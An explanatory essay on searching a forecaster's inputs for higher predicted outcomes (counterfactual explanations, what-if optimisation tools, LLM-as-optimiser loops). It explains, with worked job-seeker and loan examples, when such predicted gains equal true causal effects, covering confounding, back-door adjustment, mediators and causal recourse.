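# Searching a forecaster's inputs for a better predicted outcome, and when the result is causal

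## How a search over a forecaster's inputs works

A forecaster is anything that gives a probability for an outcome, such as a statistical model fitted to past records, a language model, a betting market, or a person who has seen many similar cases. People mostly use forecasters to learn what will happen, but they can also use one to decide what to do. They change details of the case one at a time, get a new probability after each change, and carry out the version with the highest probability. For example, a borrower can vary the size of a loan, and a factory engineer can vary the settings of a furnace.

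Varying the inputs in this way is called an *input search*. The *predicted gain* of a change is the forecaster's probability for the changed input minus its probability for the original one. The *true effect* is how much the outcome's probability would shift if somebody made that change in the world. A computer can score thousands of versions in less time than it takes to plan one experiment, but the results are good advice only to the extent that the predicted gain matches the true effect. The search alone can't establish whether they match, because that depends on what causes the outcome.

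### The procedure

Suppose an employment office has a model fitted to records of past job-seekers. The records show who took a training course and who found work, but hold nothing on how motivated each person was. For one job-seeker the model gives a 37% chance of finding work without the course and a 63% chance with it, a predicted gain of 26 percentage points. The office enrols her. Step by step, this is what it did:

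1. It fixed the forecaster, $f$, and the case, $x$, which is the list of values that describe this job-seeker.
2. It listed the inputs that may change. The course is on the list and her age is not.
3. It generated candidates, each one a changed version $x'$ of the case.
4. It scored every candidate by computing $f(x')$.
5. It ranked the candidates by predicted gain, $f(x') - f(x)$.
6. It acted on the best one.

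Ranking the candidates by predicted gain gives the same order as ranking them by probability, because $f(x)$ is the same for every candidate. The steps up to and including the ranking are computations, and only the enrolment affects the job-seeker. A person has to decide which inputs can be changed, because the model will return a probability for a different age or country of birth just as it does for a different course.

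A search over one yes-or-no input has only one alternative to score. Most searches cover many inputs, and then the searcher's exact goal matters.

### The smallest change and the highest probability

A rejected loan applicant wants to know the least she would have to change to get over the bank's threshold. The employment office wants the highest chance of work it can get. Both can use the procedure above, but they are solving different problems. With $A$ for the set of allowed candidates, $t$ for the target probability, $d(x, x')$ for the distance between the original and the candidate, and $r(x')$ for how implausible the candidate is, the applicant's problem is

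$$\min_{x' \in A}\; d(x, x') + \mu\, r(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge t$$

and the office's problem is

$$\max_{x' \in A}\; f(x') - \lambda\, d(x, x') - \mu\, r(x').$$

The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how heavily the search penalizes large changes and odd-looking candidates. If both are zero, the office searches only for the highest model output.

Computer scientists call the solution to the applicant's problem a *counterfactual explanation*. The name comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, who were looking for a way to explain automated decisions under European data protection law without describing the inside of the model. Their example is an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. To find such statements for a target score $y'$ they solve

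$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

Here $\lambda$ is a penalty for missing the target. The search starts with a low penalty and raises it in rounds until the prediction is close enough to $y'$, while the distance term keeps the candidate near the original. The distance is the sum of the changes in each input, each divided by that input's median absolute deviation, which measures how far people typically lie from the median. If incomes typically lie £10,000 from the median, the move from £30,000 to £45,000 adds 1.5 to the distance. This distance tends to produce answers that change only one or two inputs, which makes them easy to state in a sentence.

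The choice of distance strongly affects the results. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict first-year law school grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, and race restricted to the two values in the data, the search gave one student an earlier grade average of 8.4 and another an average of −1.6. Grades have a much narrower range than exam scores, so even implausible changes to them added little to the distance. With the weighted distance, the search left grades unchanged and moved exam scores only to plausible values, but it also changed the race of the two black students to white. Changing race is useless as advice, but it shows that the network's prediction depends on race.

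A single run can give different answers to the two problems. An example in MathWorks' documentation for *counterfactuals*, a function added to MATLAB in 2026, concerns a firm with a predicted credit rating of "poor". The nearest candidate with a "good" rating is at distance 0.077 and has a score of 0.67. Another candidate, at distance 0.110, has a score of 0.87. The nearest candidate would also be strange advice. It raises the market value of the firm's equity relative to its debt, but it cuts working capital from −0.12 to −1.68 times total assets and turns a small operating profit into a loss of about a quarter of total assets. The search returns it because the example's decision tree rates such a firm "good".

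The plausibility term $r(x')$ keeps out candidates unlike anything in the data. *counterfactuals* (Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues, 2025), which describes their software package of the same name, measures it as a weighted distance to the closest cases in the training data. A search can also exclude bad candidates outright. *PACE* (2026) restricts the search to a set of valid inputs and measures distance by the number of inputs changed. The need for such restrictions is clearest with images. Wachter and colleagues point out that their method is nearly the same as the one researchers use to fool image classifiers. Changes too small for a person to notice cause the classifier to put a picture in a different class, apparently because the altered picture lies slightly outside the space of real images.

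Plausibility means only that cases like $x'$ occur. Some people certainly took the course and found work, but that doesn't show what effect the course had on them.

### How candidates are generated

The simplest method is a grid search, which scores every combination of some chosen values for each changeable input. Three inputs with twenty values each make 8,000 combinations, and ten such inputs make about ten trillion. Grid search in *What-if and Optimizer*, a tool from the machine-learning software company DataRobot, can therefore vary at most three inputs. For up to 30 inputs, the tool offers particle swarm search, which gradually moves many candidate combinations at once towards the best ones found so far.

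Gradient ascent needs more knowledge of the forecaster. If $f$ is a smooth function such as a neural network, its gradient $\nabla f$ gives the direction in which a small change to the inputs raises the output fastest, and the search repeats the step

$$x' \leftarrow x' + \eta\, \nabla f(x')$$

with a small step size $\eta$. Wachter and colleagues used the gradient method that trains the network in the first place, applied to their own objective. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the network's weights, while the search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data. A search of this kind can stop at a local optimum, so they started it from several random points and kept the best result. It cannot work on a decision tree, whose output moves in jumps, or on a person.

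Evolutionary search needs only scores. It starts with a population of candidates, makes new ones by altering candidates at random or mixing the values of two, keeps the better ones and repeats. The package by Dandl and colleagues includes a version that minimises four quantities together: the gap to the desired prediction, the distance from the original, the number of altered inputs and the implausibility. It returns every candidate that no other candidate beats on all four, and the user chooses among them. Two other methods in the package use real cases from the records. One returns the most similar real case with the desired prediction. The other finds a similar real case and copies its values, one at a time, into the original until it gets the desired prediction.

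When each score takes a lot of time or computation to obtain, Bayesian optimisation chooses candidates more carefully. It fits a rough statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next candidate, favouring regions where the score is likely to be good or is still uncertain. The MathWorks function works this way and by default stops after 50 candidates.

These methods suit inputs that fit in a table. If the input is text, such as a job application or a fundraising letter, there is no obvious grid to search or gradient to follow, so a language model can propose the rewrites instead. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe the standard loop in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. The prompt contains earlier candidates with their scores, the language model writes new ones, a separate step scores them, and the new candidates and scores go into the next prompt. They used the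 loop mainly to find better instructions for language models. Their best instructions beat human-written ones by up to 8% on school mathematics problems and by up to 50% on harder reasoning tasks.

That success only partly carries over to an input search. Yang and colleagues measured each instruction's score by trying it out and counting correct answers, whereas the score in an input search is a forecast of a result nobody has seen yet. The loop's performance as a search method also degrades at about 20 variables, according to *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a later survey with the same main title. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) reports that language models do relatively well on symbolic and verbal problems and poorly on continuous numerical ones.

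With any method, a more thorough search finds candidates with higher scores. Their real outcomes may not improve by the same amount, because the highest estimate tends to be an overestimate (the *optimiser's curse*).

### Optimising the outcome as a standard function

Analysts have long used software for "what-if analysis", a term that *Praxa* (2025) uses to cover scenario modelling, sensitivity analysis, counterfactual analysis and related techniques. Several commercial packages also search for the best inputs automatically, so analysts do not need to write the search from scratch.

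*Prescriptive Analytics (Model Simulator)*, from the documentation for an older version of the data-analysis program RapidMiner, describes a component that uses an evolutionary search to find inputs that make a user's model produce a desired output. The user can maximise or minimise the model's confidence in a class, keep numerical values within one, two or three standard deviations of the average, and hold chosen inputs constant. The example model predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The user fixes age at 40 and sex at female, since a passenger cannot easily change those, and the search returns a first-class ticket for $133 and travel with one parent or child. With those choices, according to the documentation, "you will have a 99% likelihood of survival".

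The 99% is somewhat doubtful even as a prediction, because the model is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats its inputs as independent once the outcome is given. A first-class ticket and a high fare are largely the same fact, so the model counts it twice. The advice has a separate weakness, which is that the data show how often passengers with expensive tickets survived, not what would have happened to a given woman if she had bought one.

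In DataRobot's tool, the user marks some inputs as "flexible features" and sets limits on them, and the software finds the maximum or minimum predicted value within those limits. The objective can include penalties. One example maximises predicted sales minus a penalty for every dollar of advertising and a further penalty for exceeding a budget of $100,000. These penalties serve as the distance term $\lambda\, d(x, x')$.

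Dataiku, another vendor, has a separate button for each of the two problems. In Dataiku's *Advanced What if? simulators*, "Explore neighborhood" looks for small changes that flip a classification, such as the one for a customer with a 71% predicted chance of cancelling a subscription. "Optimize outcome" looks for inputs that minimize a numerical prediction, maximize it or bring it to a chosen value. Dataiku's *Methods for Model Exploration* explains that the software gives each result a plausibility percentage. A value of 25% means that a quarter of the training cases look more like outliers than the result does. In the company's demonstration, a search for a concrete mix with a strength of 61 produced recipes with low plausibility, and the guide suggests changing the constraints or the target.

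Vendors describe the results of the search differently. Microsoft's *Counterfactuals analysis and what-if* recommends the technique for working out what users can do to get a desirable outcome "from the model", which carefully limits the claim to the prediction. In a product announcement, DataRobot promised customers they could analyse the "cause-and-effect of different variables on a predicted outcome". This is strictly correct, because the inputs do cause the prediction, but a sales manager is unlikely to read it that strictly. Dataiku's manual has a separate chapter, *Causal Prediction*, for models in which the user names a treatment and an outcome, so the company at least treats estimating an effect as a different task from optimising a prediction.

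### True of the model, true of the world

A counterfactual explanation is always true of the model, which anyone can check by entering $x'$ and reading off $f(x')$, but it need not be true of the world. Wachter and colleagues compare the model to a person, S, who holds a belief for some reason, and write that "such statements only describe S's beliefs, which need not reflect reality". In their example, someone trusts a man because he is a Capricorn. This person would trust him less if he had another star sign, but that is not evidence about whether Capricorns are trustworthy.

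They stopped there because accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to a layperson, and because a person who wants to find an error in her file or contest a decision needs only to know how the model responds. For a loan, changing the model's output can even seem the same as changing the outcome, because the bank's model makes the decision. If the applicant's income reaches £45,000 and all her other inputs stay the same, the model approves her.

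The problem is the assumption that the other inputs stay the same. Dandl and colleagues note that a higher income usually comes with a new position and more years of experience, so other inputs change too. They conclude that explanations that don't account for causal relations are in general unsuitable as recommendations. In the simplest causal model in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026), the features are independent and each contributes separately to the outcome. A person can change one input and count on the others staying the same only if something like that model holds. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) object in *Algorithmic Recourse* that the explanation shows which input values to reach but not how to reach them.

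When the forecaster only predicts an event and does not make the decision, changing the prediction may not change the event. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) separates *acceptance*, a change in the model's prediction, from *improvement*, a change in the real state that the model predicts. Acceptance may be enough for the borrower, but the job-seeker needs improvement, because a prediction of 63% does not itself get them a job. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the main algorithms for counterfactual explanations and concluded that they return spurious correlations where a decision-maker needs causes and effects. This conclusion is harsh, since the methods' inventors never claimed to find causes, but it is a fair warning to anyone who acts on the results.

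The conditional probability $P(Y \mid X)$ is how likely the outcome $Y$ is among cases where we observe $X$. The interventional probability $P(Y \mid do(X))$ is how likely $Y$ is if someone sets $X$ from outside, regardless of what it would otherwise have been. For the job-seeker, $P(\text{work} \mid \text{course})$ is the share who found work among similar people who took the course. $P(\text{work} \mid do(\text{course}))$ is the share who would find work if the office put all similar people on the course, including those who would never have signed up. A model fitted to ordinary records estimates the conditional probability, and an input search compares two of these estimates.

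Observing and imposing can give different numbers when there is a *confounder*, something that influences both the input and the outcome and so links them even if neither affects the other. Yan and Wang (2023), in *Self-Interpretable Time Series Prediction with Counterfactual Explanations*, give the example of a model that predicts sleep stages from breathing. Older people tend to breathe less regularly at night and also lie awake more, so some of the link between irregular breathing and wakefulness comes from age. They therefore write the search for the best input with the imposed version of the probability:

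$$x^{cf} = \arg\max_{x'} \sum_u P(Y = y^{cf} \mid do(X = x'), u)\; P(u \mid x, y).$$

Here $y^{cf}$ is the desired outcome and $u$ represents background variables such as age. The method infers $u$ from the observed breathing $x$ and the predicted sleep stage $y$, holds it fixed, sets the breathing to each candidate $x'$, and keeps the candidate that makes the desired outcome most likely. The formula targets the right quantity, but computing it requires assumptions about which variables influence which, and an ordinary input search leaves these assumptions unstated.

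At the employment office, motivation is an obvious alternative explanation for the predicted gain. Motivated people may be more likely to sign up for a course and also more likely to find work with or without one, and the model has no data that distinguishes them from other people. A *randomised trial*, an experiment in which chance decides who gets the changed input, is one way to find out what the course does. If the office drew lots for places, motivation could not influence who got one. The two groups would differ only by chance before the course, so a difference in how many later found work would be an estimate of the course's average effect. The office has only its records and its model, and has to judge from them how much of the 26 points it would get by enrolling people who had not chosen to come.

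## When a difference between two predictions is a causal effect

The office could work out the answer if it knew how motivation affects both course-taking and work. Suppose that half of its job-seekers are motivated, and that 80% of the motivated and 20% of the others take the course. Motivated people have a 70% chance of finding work with the course and 65% without it. For everyone else the chances are 35% and 30%. The course therefore adds 5 percentage points for everybody. Among 1,000 job-seekers the numbers are:

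| Group | People | Chance of work | Number who find work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated, took the course | 400 | 70% | 280 |
| Motivated, no course | 100 | 65% | 65 |
| Others, took the course | 100 | 35% | 35 |
| Others, no course | 400 | 30% | 120 |

The model has no data on motivation, so it groups motivated and unmotivated people together. Of the 500 people who took the course, 280 + 35 = 315 found work, or 63%. Of the 500 who did not, 65 + 120 = 185 found work, or 37%. Both percentages are accurate predictions. If the office knows only that someone chose to take the course, 63% is the correct forecast of her chance of finding work.

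The predicted gain of 26 points reflects both the course and a difference in motivation. Of the people who took the course, 80% are motivated, compared with 20% of those who didn't, a difference of 60 points. Motivated people are 35 points more likely to find work than unmotivated people who made the same choice about the course. Motivation therefore accounts for 0.6 × 35 = 21 points of the gain, and the course accounts for the other 5.

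If the office had recorded motivation, it could remove the 21 points by comparing the same mix of motivated and unmotivated people with and without the course. Half of all job-seekers are motivated, so the chance of work would be 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 35% = 52.5% with the course and 0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 30% = 47.5% without it. The difference of 5 points is the true effect. Assigning places by lottery would give the same two figures, apart from chance variation.

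### The back-door condition

This calculation is called *adjustment*, and it works for any set of variables that meets a certain condition. Write $Z$ for the variables held fixed, which in the example is motivation alone. The conditional probability is

$$P(Y \mid X = x) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X = x, Z = z)\, P(Z = z \mid X = x)$$

and the adjustment formula for the interventional probability is

$$P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X = x, Z = z)\, P(Z = z).$$

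The two formulas differ only in their weights. The conditional probability uses the mix of motivated and unmotivated people among those who actually have $X = x$, and 80% of those who took the course are motivated. The interventional probability uses the mix in the whole population, where 50% are motivated.

The adjustment formula is correct if $Z$ satisfies the *back-door condition*. This condition uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. A back-door path is a path between $X$ and $Y$ that begins with an arrow into $X$, such as course ← motivation → work. According to the survey *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning*, $Z$ must block every such path and contain nothing that $X$ affects. Holding motivation fixed blocks the path in the example, because among equally motivated people, knowing who took the course gives no information about motivation.

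The condition can hold even if the office hasn't recorded every cause of finding work. Suppose motivated people take the course more often only because caseworkers recommend it to them more often. Holding the recommendation fixed would then block the path through motivation, even if nobody had measured motivation.

The diagram has to come from knowledge of how people get onto the course, because many diagrams fit the records equally well. More records of the same kind don't help. With a million more job-seekers and no data on motivation, the office would estimate the 26-point difference more precisely but still wouldn't know how much of it the course caused.

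### Averaging a model's predictions

An ordinary predictive model can do the adjustment without any special causal software. Analysts often examine a model with a *partial dependence plot*, which shows how its average prediction changes as one input changes. *Random forest versus logistic regression*, a benchmark comparison of two common kinds of model, gives the formula. In the notation used here it is

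$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x, z_i).$$

The analyst sets the chosen input to $x$ in all $N$ records, leaves the other inputs $z_i$ unchanged, and averages the model's predictions.

The statisticians Qingyuan Zhao and Trevor Hastie pointed out that this is the same as the adjustment formula. The prediction $f(x, z)$ estimates $P(Y \mid X = x, Z = z)$, and averaging over the records weights each value of $z$ by how often it occurs. If the office's model included motivation, the plot would show 52.5% with the course and 47.5% without, but with the current model it shows 63% and 37%. The software does the same calculation in both cases, and its output doesn't indicate which result is the causal effect.

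An input search for one job-seeker skips the averaging and computes $f(x', z) - f(x, z)$ for her $z$. If the model is accurate and its other inputs satisfy the back-door condition, this difference is the average effect among people who share her values of $z$. She may gain more or less than that average, since people with identical records can respond differently to the same course.

### Overlap and a well-defined change

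Besides measuring the right variables, we need data that include the cases to compare. Suppose every motivated person took the course and nobody else did. The records would show 70% of course-takers finding work and 30% of the others, but no analysis could determine how much of the 40-point gap was due to the course and how much to motivation. *Overlap* rules this out by requiring $P(X = x \mid Z = z)$ to be above zero for every value of $x$ being compared and every $z$ that occurs.

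A model will still return a prediction when overlap fails. The training data contain no motivated person who didn't take the course, so the model extends the pattern it fitted elsewhere, such as a straight line. Partial dependence plots often have this problem because they overwrite one input in every record regardless of the others. For example, a plot for years of work experience will include predictions for 20-year-olds with 30 years of experience. The plausibility penalties in search software give some protection by keeping candidates close to real cases.

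The change also needs to be well defined. "Take the course" could mean two weeks of interview practice or six months of welding, and if the records don't distinguish them, the estimated effect is an average that may apply to neither. The effect can also depend on how the change is made. *Learning Optimal Interventions* (Mueller, Reshef and colleagues, 2017) discusses software that advises writers to make the language of an article more positive. A writer can add positive adjectives, which makes the article longer, or replace existing words, which doesn't. If length also affects how many people read the article, "more positive" describes at least two changes with different effects.

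A single step, such as taking a better-paid job, can also change several inputs at once. When the forecaster is a language model, a small edit to the text can change what the model infers about details the text leaves out.

### One model rarely suits every input

Even with overlap and well-defined changes, a model that correctly predicts the effect of changing one input can be wrong about the effect of changing another. According to *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions*, an analyst who wants to predict the effect of changing one variable on another has to identify an *adjustment set*, the other variables to hold fixed. That set must account for the common causes of the input and the outcome. A different input usually has different causes and so needs a different set.

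A model can give the correct effect for one input and the wrong effect for another. In the job-seekers example, suppose the office starts recording motivation and fits a model with both motivation and the course as inputs. The model now predicts a gain of 5 points from the course, which is correct. For motivation, it compares people who made the same choice about the course and predicts a gain of 35 points. But motivation also leads people to take the course. Motivating someone would raise her chance of taking it from 20% to 80%, which would add 0.6 × 5 = 3 points to her chance of work. The true effect of motivation is therefore 38 points, provided nothing else influences both motivation and work.

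The course is a *mediator* here, a variable through which the input affects the outcome. Holding a mediator fixed removes the part of the effect that passes through it. To get the full 38 points, the office would need a model that leaves out the course, and that model couldn't be used to estimate the effect of the course itself.

The epidemiologists Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland named this mistake the *Table 2 fallacy*. Medical papers often list every coefficient of a regression model in their second table, and readers take each one as the total effect of its variable. A search over all the inputs of one model automatically makes the same mistake when it ranks the gain for motivation against the gain for the course, although one is a partial effect and the other a total effect.

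The 3 missing points are a small error, but including a mediator can hide an effect completely. Suppose the course helps people only because most of them earn a certificate from it, and some other people earn the same certificate elsewhere. A model that includes the certificate will predict no gain from the course, since people with the same certificate do equally well whether or not they took the course. A search over this model would drop the course, even though it is the most useful thing the office can offer.

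Holding a *common effect* fixed causes a different problem. Suppose motivation plays no role, the course is useless, half of all job-seekers have good contacts, and contacts are unrelated to who takes the course. People with contacts have a 60% chance of work, and people without them have a 30% chance. Everyone who took the course or has contacts gets an invitation to a jobs fair, which doesn't affect anyone's chance of work. The office records the invitations but not the contacts.

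Invited people who didn't take the course all have contacts, because otherwise they wouldn't have been invited, and 60% of them find work. Only half of the invited people who took the course have contacts, and 45% of that group find work. For anyone invited to the fair, the model therefore predicts that the course lowers the chance of work by 15 points, although its true effect is zero. This error comes from including the invitation as an input. Without that input, the model would predict 45% for everybody, with or without the course.

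Leaving out everything that happens after the course would solve the problem in both cases. This rule is simple to apply to one input, but a search over twenty inputs would need a separate list of what to leave out for each, and often a separate model.

### Changing what the input causes

Another solution is to keep the later variables in the model and update them whenever the search changes something that affects them. Karimi and colleagues propose this for *recourse*, advice on what a person could change to get a better decision from a model. They treat each piece of advice as an intervention in a causal model of the person's circumstances.

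In their example, a bank grants a loan if an applicant's salary plus five times her account balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 is $25,000 short. An ordinary search tells her to raise her salary to $100,000 or her balance to $30,000. However, people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a higher salary also raises the balance. The causal calculation has three steps:

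1. Work out what is particular to this applicant. Thirty per cent of her salary is $22,500 and she has $25,000, so she has $2,500 from other sources.
2. Make the change, for instance by setting her salary to $85,000.
3. Recompute everything the change affects. Her balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

With a $10,000 raise, the bank's formula gives $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, and she gets the loan. The ordinary search returned a larger raise, $25,000.

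Ignoring the consequences of a change can also make advice useless. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who use a model that predicts yield to choose a site for a rice paddy. The model may favour higher ground at a given temperature, but the temperature falls by about 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude. If the farmers move uphill, the predicted yield might not improve at all.

Karimi and colleagues prove that changing inputs to the values found by an ordinary search is guaranteed to produce the predicted result only if the changed inputs don't affect any of the others. The applicant could avoid this problem by holding all the other inputs at their old values, but then they couldn't save any of a raise, because that would change their savings.

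The effect of a change also depends on whether it adds to the existing causes or replaces them. If the applicant borrows money from her family, the loan adds to her balance and she keeps saving from her salary. If the farmers build a heated greenhouse, the altitude no longer determines the temperature around the plants. Whoever runs the search has to know which kind of change it is making.

Karimi and colleagues used German credit records to compare ordinary and causal advice for 50 people whom a model had rated unfavourably. Following the ordinary advice took on average 39% more effort than following the causal advice when the model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the ordinary advice was to wait six years, while the causal advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less.

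These figures show that the advice differs, but they aren't independent evidence that the causal advice is better. Karimi and colleagues calculated the results of each change with the same causal equations that produced their advice, which they had fitted to the data by linear regression. They also proved that the causal search can never do worse if the equations are right. The method assumes no hidden confounders, and it is designed only to get the bank's acceptance, not to bring about improvement.

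### When the right order is enough

So far the aim has been to get the size of an effect right, but a person who only has to choose between options may not need it. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, make the best case for using imperfect predictions to make decisions. They write the effect of an action on people with characteristics $x$ as

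$$\tau(x) = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid x\,],$$

where $Y(1)$ is a person's outcome with the action and $Y(0)$ the outcome without it. The right decision is to act whenever $\tau(x)$ is above zero, or above some threshold that covers the cost. If the course costs nothing, an estimate of 26 points leads to the same decision as the true figure of 5. They measure the quality of a decision by its *regret*, which is how much worse the outcome is than under the best available choice. Here the estimate is wrong by 21 points and the regret is zero.

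The choice between two options depends on how their biases compare. Let options A and B have true effects $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$, and let the forecaster overstate them by $b_A$ and $b_B$. It ranks A above B if

$$(\tau_A - \tau_B) + (b_A - b_B) > 0.$$

The predictions rank the two options correctly unless the difference between their biases favours the worse option by more than the true gap between the options. Equal biases cancel, so they never change the ranking.

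Suppose the office also offers personal coaching, which adds 12 points for everyone. If coaching attracts motivated people as strongly as the course does, its predicted gain is 12 + 21 = 33 points, against 26 for the course, and the office correctly picks coaching. If motivated people are no more likely than others to ask for coaching, its predicted gain is 12 points, which is accurate, but the office picks the course because 26 is higher. Each job-seeker then gains 7 points less than they would have from coaching. In this example, the office chooses correctly only if the bias for coaching is more than 14 points, so the more accurate estimate for coaching leads to the worse decision.

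Biased records can even lead to better decisions than a small unbiased experiment. Suppose the course is worth its cost when it adds at least 3 points, and a small randomised trial estimates its effect with a standard error of 4 points. About 31% of the time, the trial's estimate will fall below 3 and the office will wrongly reject the course. The large set of records will give a figure close to 26 every time and lead to the right decision. If the course has to add 10 points to be worth its cost, the trial will lead to the wrong decision about 11% of the time, and the records will do so every time. Fernández-Loría and Provost make this argument with diagrams of a biased model with plenty of data and an unbiased model with little.

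Another test used data from almost 14 million users of the advertising platform Criteo, which had chosen at random who would see an advertisement. One model estimated how much the advertisement raised each user's chance of making a purchase or taking a similar step. The other predicted only the chance that a user would do so without seeing the advertisement. Although the second model had less than a sixth of the training data, it was better at identifying the users the advertisement affected most. People who were likely to buy anyway were also the most influenced by the advertisement, and buying is easier to predict than a change in buying.

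This result concerns a different choice from the one an input search is used for. Criteo needed to choose which people to show an advertisement, whereas the employment office needs to choose among several actions for one person. The predictive model had no data on anyone who saw the advertisement, so it couldn't have been used to calculate a predicted gain. Fernández-Loría and Provost limit their claim to cases where outcomes and effects are correlated and the predictions are used only to rank people. They note that predictive models have done badly at choosing which customers should get offers meant to keep them from leaving, and that such offers can have a negative effect.

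It is harder to know when the order is right. Fernández-Loría and Provost suggest that it should stay right if people select into an action more strongly the more it helps them, but they offer this as an intuition that still needs mathematical treatment. The office would have to know that the course and the coaching attract similar people, which is a causal assumption about how people sign up. This may be easier to judge than the size of each bias, and it is most believable when the options are very similar, such as the same course on two days. An input search usually compares many dissimilar changes, and it tends to pick one whose error happens to be large and favourable.

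### Learning interventions from recorded data

Mueller and colleagues started from the opposite direction and asked what one would have to assume for an ordinary statistical model to be enough. Their method learns from records in which nobody has carried out any intervention, and it recommends changes to one case or to a whole population. It rests on these assumptions:

- The inputs influence the outcome, and the outcome doesn't influence the inputs.
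- The outcome equals $f(x)$ plus random noise that is unrelated to the inputs, which rules out hidden confounders.
- The same function $f$ applies after an intervention as before it.
- Whoever makes the change can set the chosen inputs exactly and leave the others as they were.

The guarantees also require a form of overlap, meaning that the density of the data never falls below some positive number $a$. The bound on the error contains the term $1/a$, so the guarantee gets weaker as this minimum density falls. If all the assumptions hold, the estimated gain approaches the true gain as the number of records grows.

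The method is deliberately cautious. It fits a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each gain, and it looks for the change with the highest value near the bottom of that range:

$$\max_{x'}\; Q_{\alpha}\big[f(x') - f(x)\big].$$

Here $Q_\alpha$ is the value that the gain exceeds with probability $1 - \alpha$, and Mueller and colleagues usually set $\alpha$ to 0.05. Leaving the case alone always scores zero, so the method recommends no change unless it finds one that is very likely to help. This protects against errors from having too little data, but not against confounding. With enough records, the office's model would assign almost all its probability to gains near 26 points, and the method would recommend the course even though that estimate of its effect is wrong.

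Mueller and colleagues compared the method's choices with real interventions in yeast. Using 161 measurements of gene activity, the method chose which of ten regulatory genes to switch off to reduce the activity of each of 16 target genes. Other researchers had already switched off each of the ten in the laboratory, so the true effects were known. The method's choices were the best or close to the best, and it avoided the harmful choices that simpler regressions produced. For one target, two regulators had almost the same statistical relationship with the target's activity, but only switching off the one the method chose strongly reduced it.

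This is good evidence that recorded data can sometimes identify a useful intervention. But the case was favourable, because biologists already knew that the regulators act on other genes and could switch off a single one precisely. There were also only sixteen targets. The assumptions are much harder to accept for Mueller and colleagues' other application, which uses 5,000 articles from the news site Mashable to learn how to make an article more widely shared. For business articles, the method tended to recommend a less positive tone and more words. But editors may give more space to important stories, which readers would share at any length.

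Karimi and colleagues reject the fourth assumption, that the other inputs stay as they were. Mueller and colleagues show that, for a change that sets some inputs to fixed values, the average predicted gain is still correct without this assumption if every direct cause of the outcome is either among the changed inputs or unaffected by them. In the office's model with motivation and the course, changing motivation alone fails this test because motivation affects the course, which is a direct cause of work. As a result, the model gives 35 points when the true effect is 38. Changing both motivation and the course passes the test.

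Mueller and colleagues also show that, with perfect knowledge of $f$, the best small set of changes passes automatically if no direct cause of the outcome influences another. In the certificate example, a search would skip the course and recommend having the certificate. This is correct, but the job-seeker still has to find out that the course is how to get one.

In simulations where changing one input also changed others, the method did about as well as one that first tried to reconstruct the whole causal diagram, except in rare cases with very small samples. Mueller and colleagues conclude that ordinary prediction is preferable when good outcomes matter more than understanding the causes. However, the simulations still met the method's basic conditions, so they included no hidden influence like motivation in the office's case. They therefore support this conclusion only where confounding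 is already under control.

### What a good forecaster must have learned

A sufficiently good forecaster might have to learn what causes what, and so deal with all these problems by itself. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their theorem is about an *agent*, which is anything that observes part of its environment and makes a decision to get the best result. The environment then changes, for example because someone forces a variable to a certain value. The agent learns what has changed but can't practise under the new conditions.

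Richens and Everitt show that if an agent makes the best decision after every change of this kind, one can reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities of everything that influences the result from its decisions. If its decisions are only nearly the best, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small regret its error grows in proportion to the regret. Conversely, anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good decisions after any such change.

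The proof finds the points at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose an agent can bet that a randomly chosen job-seeker will find work, and the odds make the bet worthwhile when the chance is above 52%. Someone now forces a share $q$ of all job-seekers to take the course and keeps the rest off it. With the figures at the start of this section, the overall chance of work is 47.5% + 5q percentage points, so the best agent starts betting at $q = 0.9$. If the course added 26 points and motivation had no effect, the chance would be 37% + 26q percentage points and the agent would switch at about $q = 0.58$. The switching point therefore shows which effect the agent's decisions imply. The full proof combines many interventions and solves for one probability after another, working backwards from the outcome to its more distant causes.

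A forecaster can still be accurate on ordinary records without having a causal model. The two versions of the world in the betting example produce identical records if nobody writes down motivation. In both, 63% of people who take the course find work and 37% of the others do. A forecaster trained on these records makes the same, equally accurate predictions in both worlds, although the course's true effect is 5 points in one and 26 in the other.

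Richens and Everitt make the same point with two variables. Even knowing exactly how often each pair of values occurs doesn't in general show which variable causes the other. They compare their theorem to the earlier *causal hierarchy theorem* of Elias Bareinboim and colleagues, which shows that observations alone are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. They also say that training an agent on many tasks gives it a reason to learn a causal model but can't make it learn one that its data do not identify.

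The theorem requires a lot of an agent, which must cope with changes to every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that coping with fewer would reveal only part of the causal model. Their proof also covers only tasks in which the decision doesn't affect the environment, as when a bettor can't influence the result. This would be a serious restriction for an input search, whose purpose is to affect the environment. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since extended the result to agents whose actions change their surroundings.

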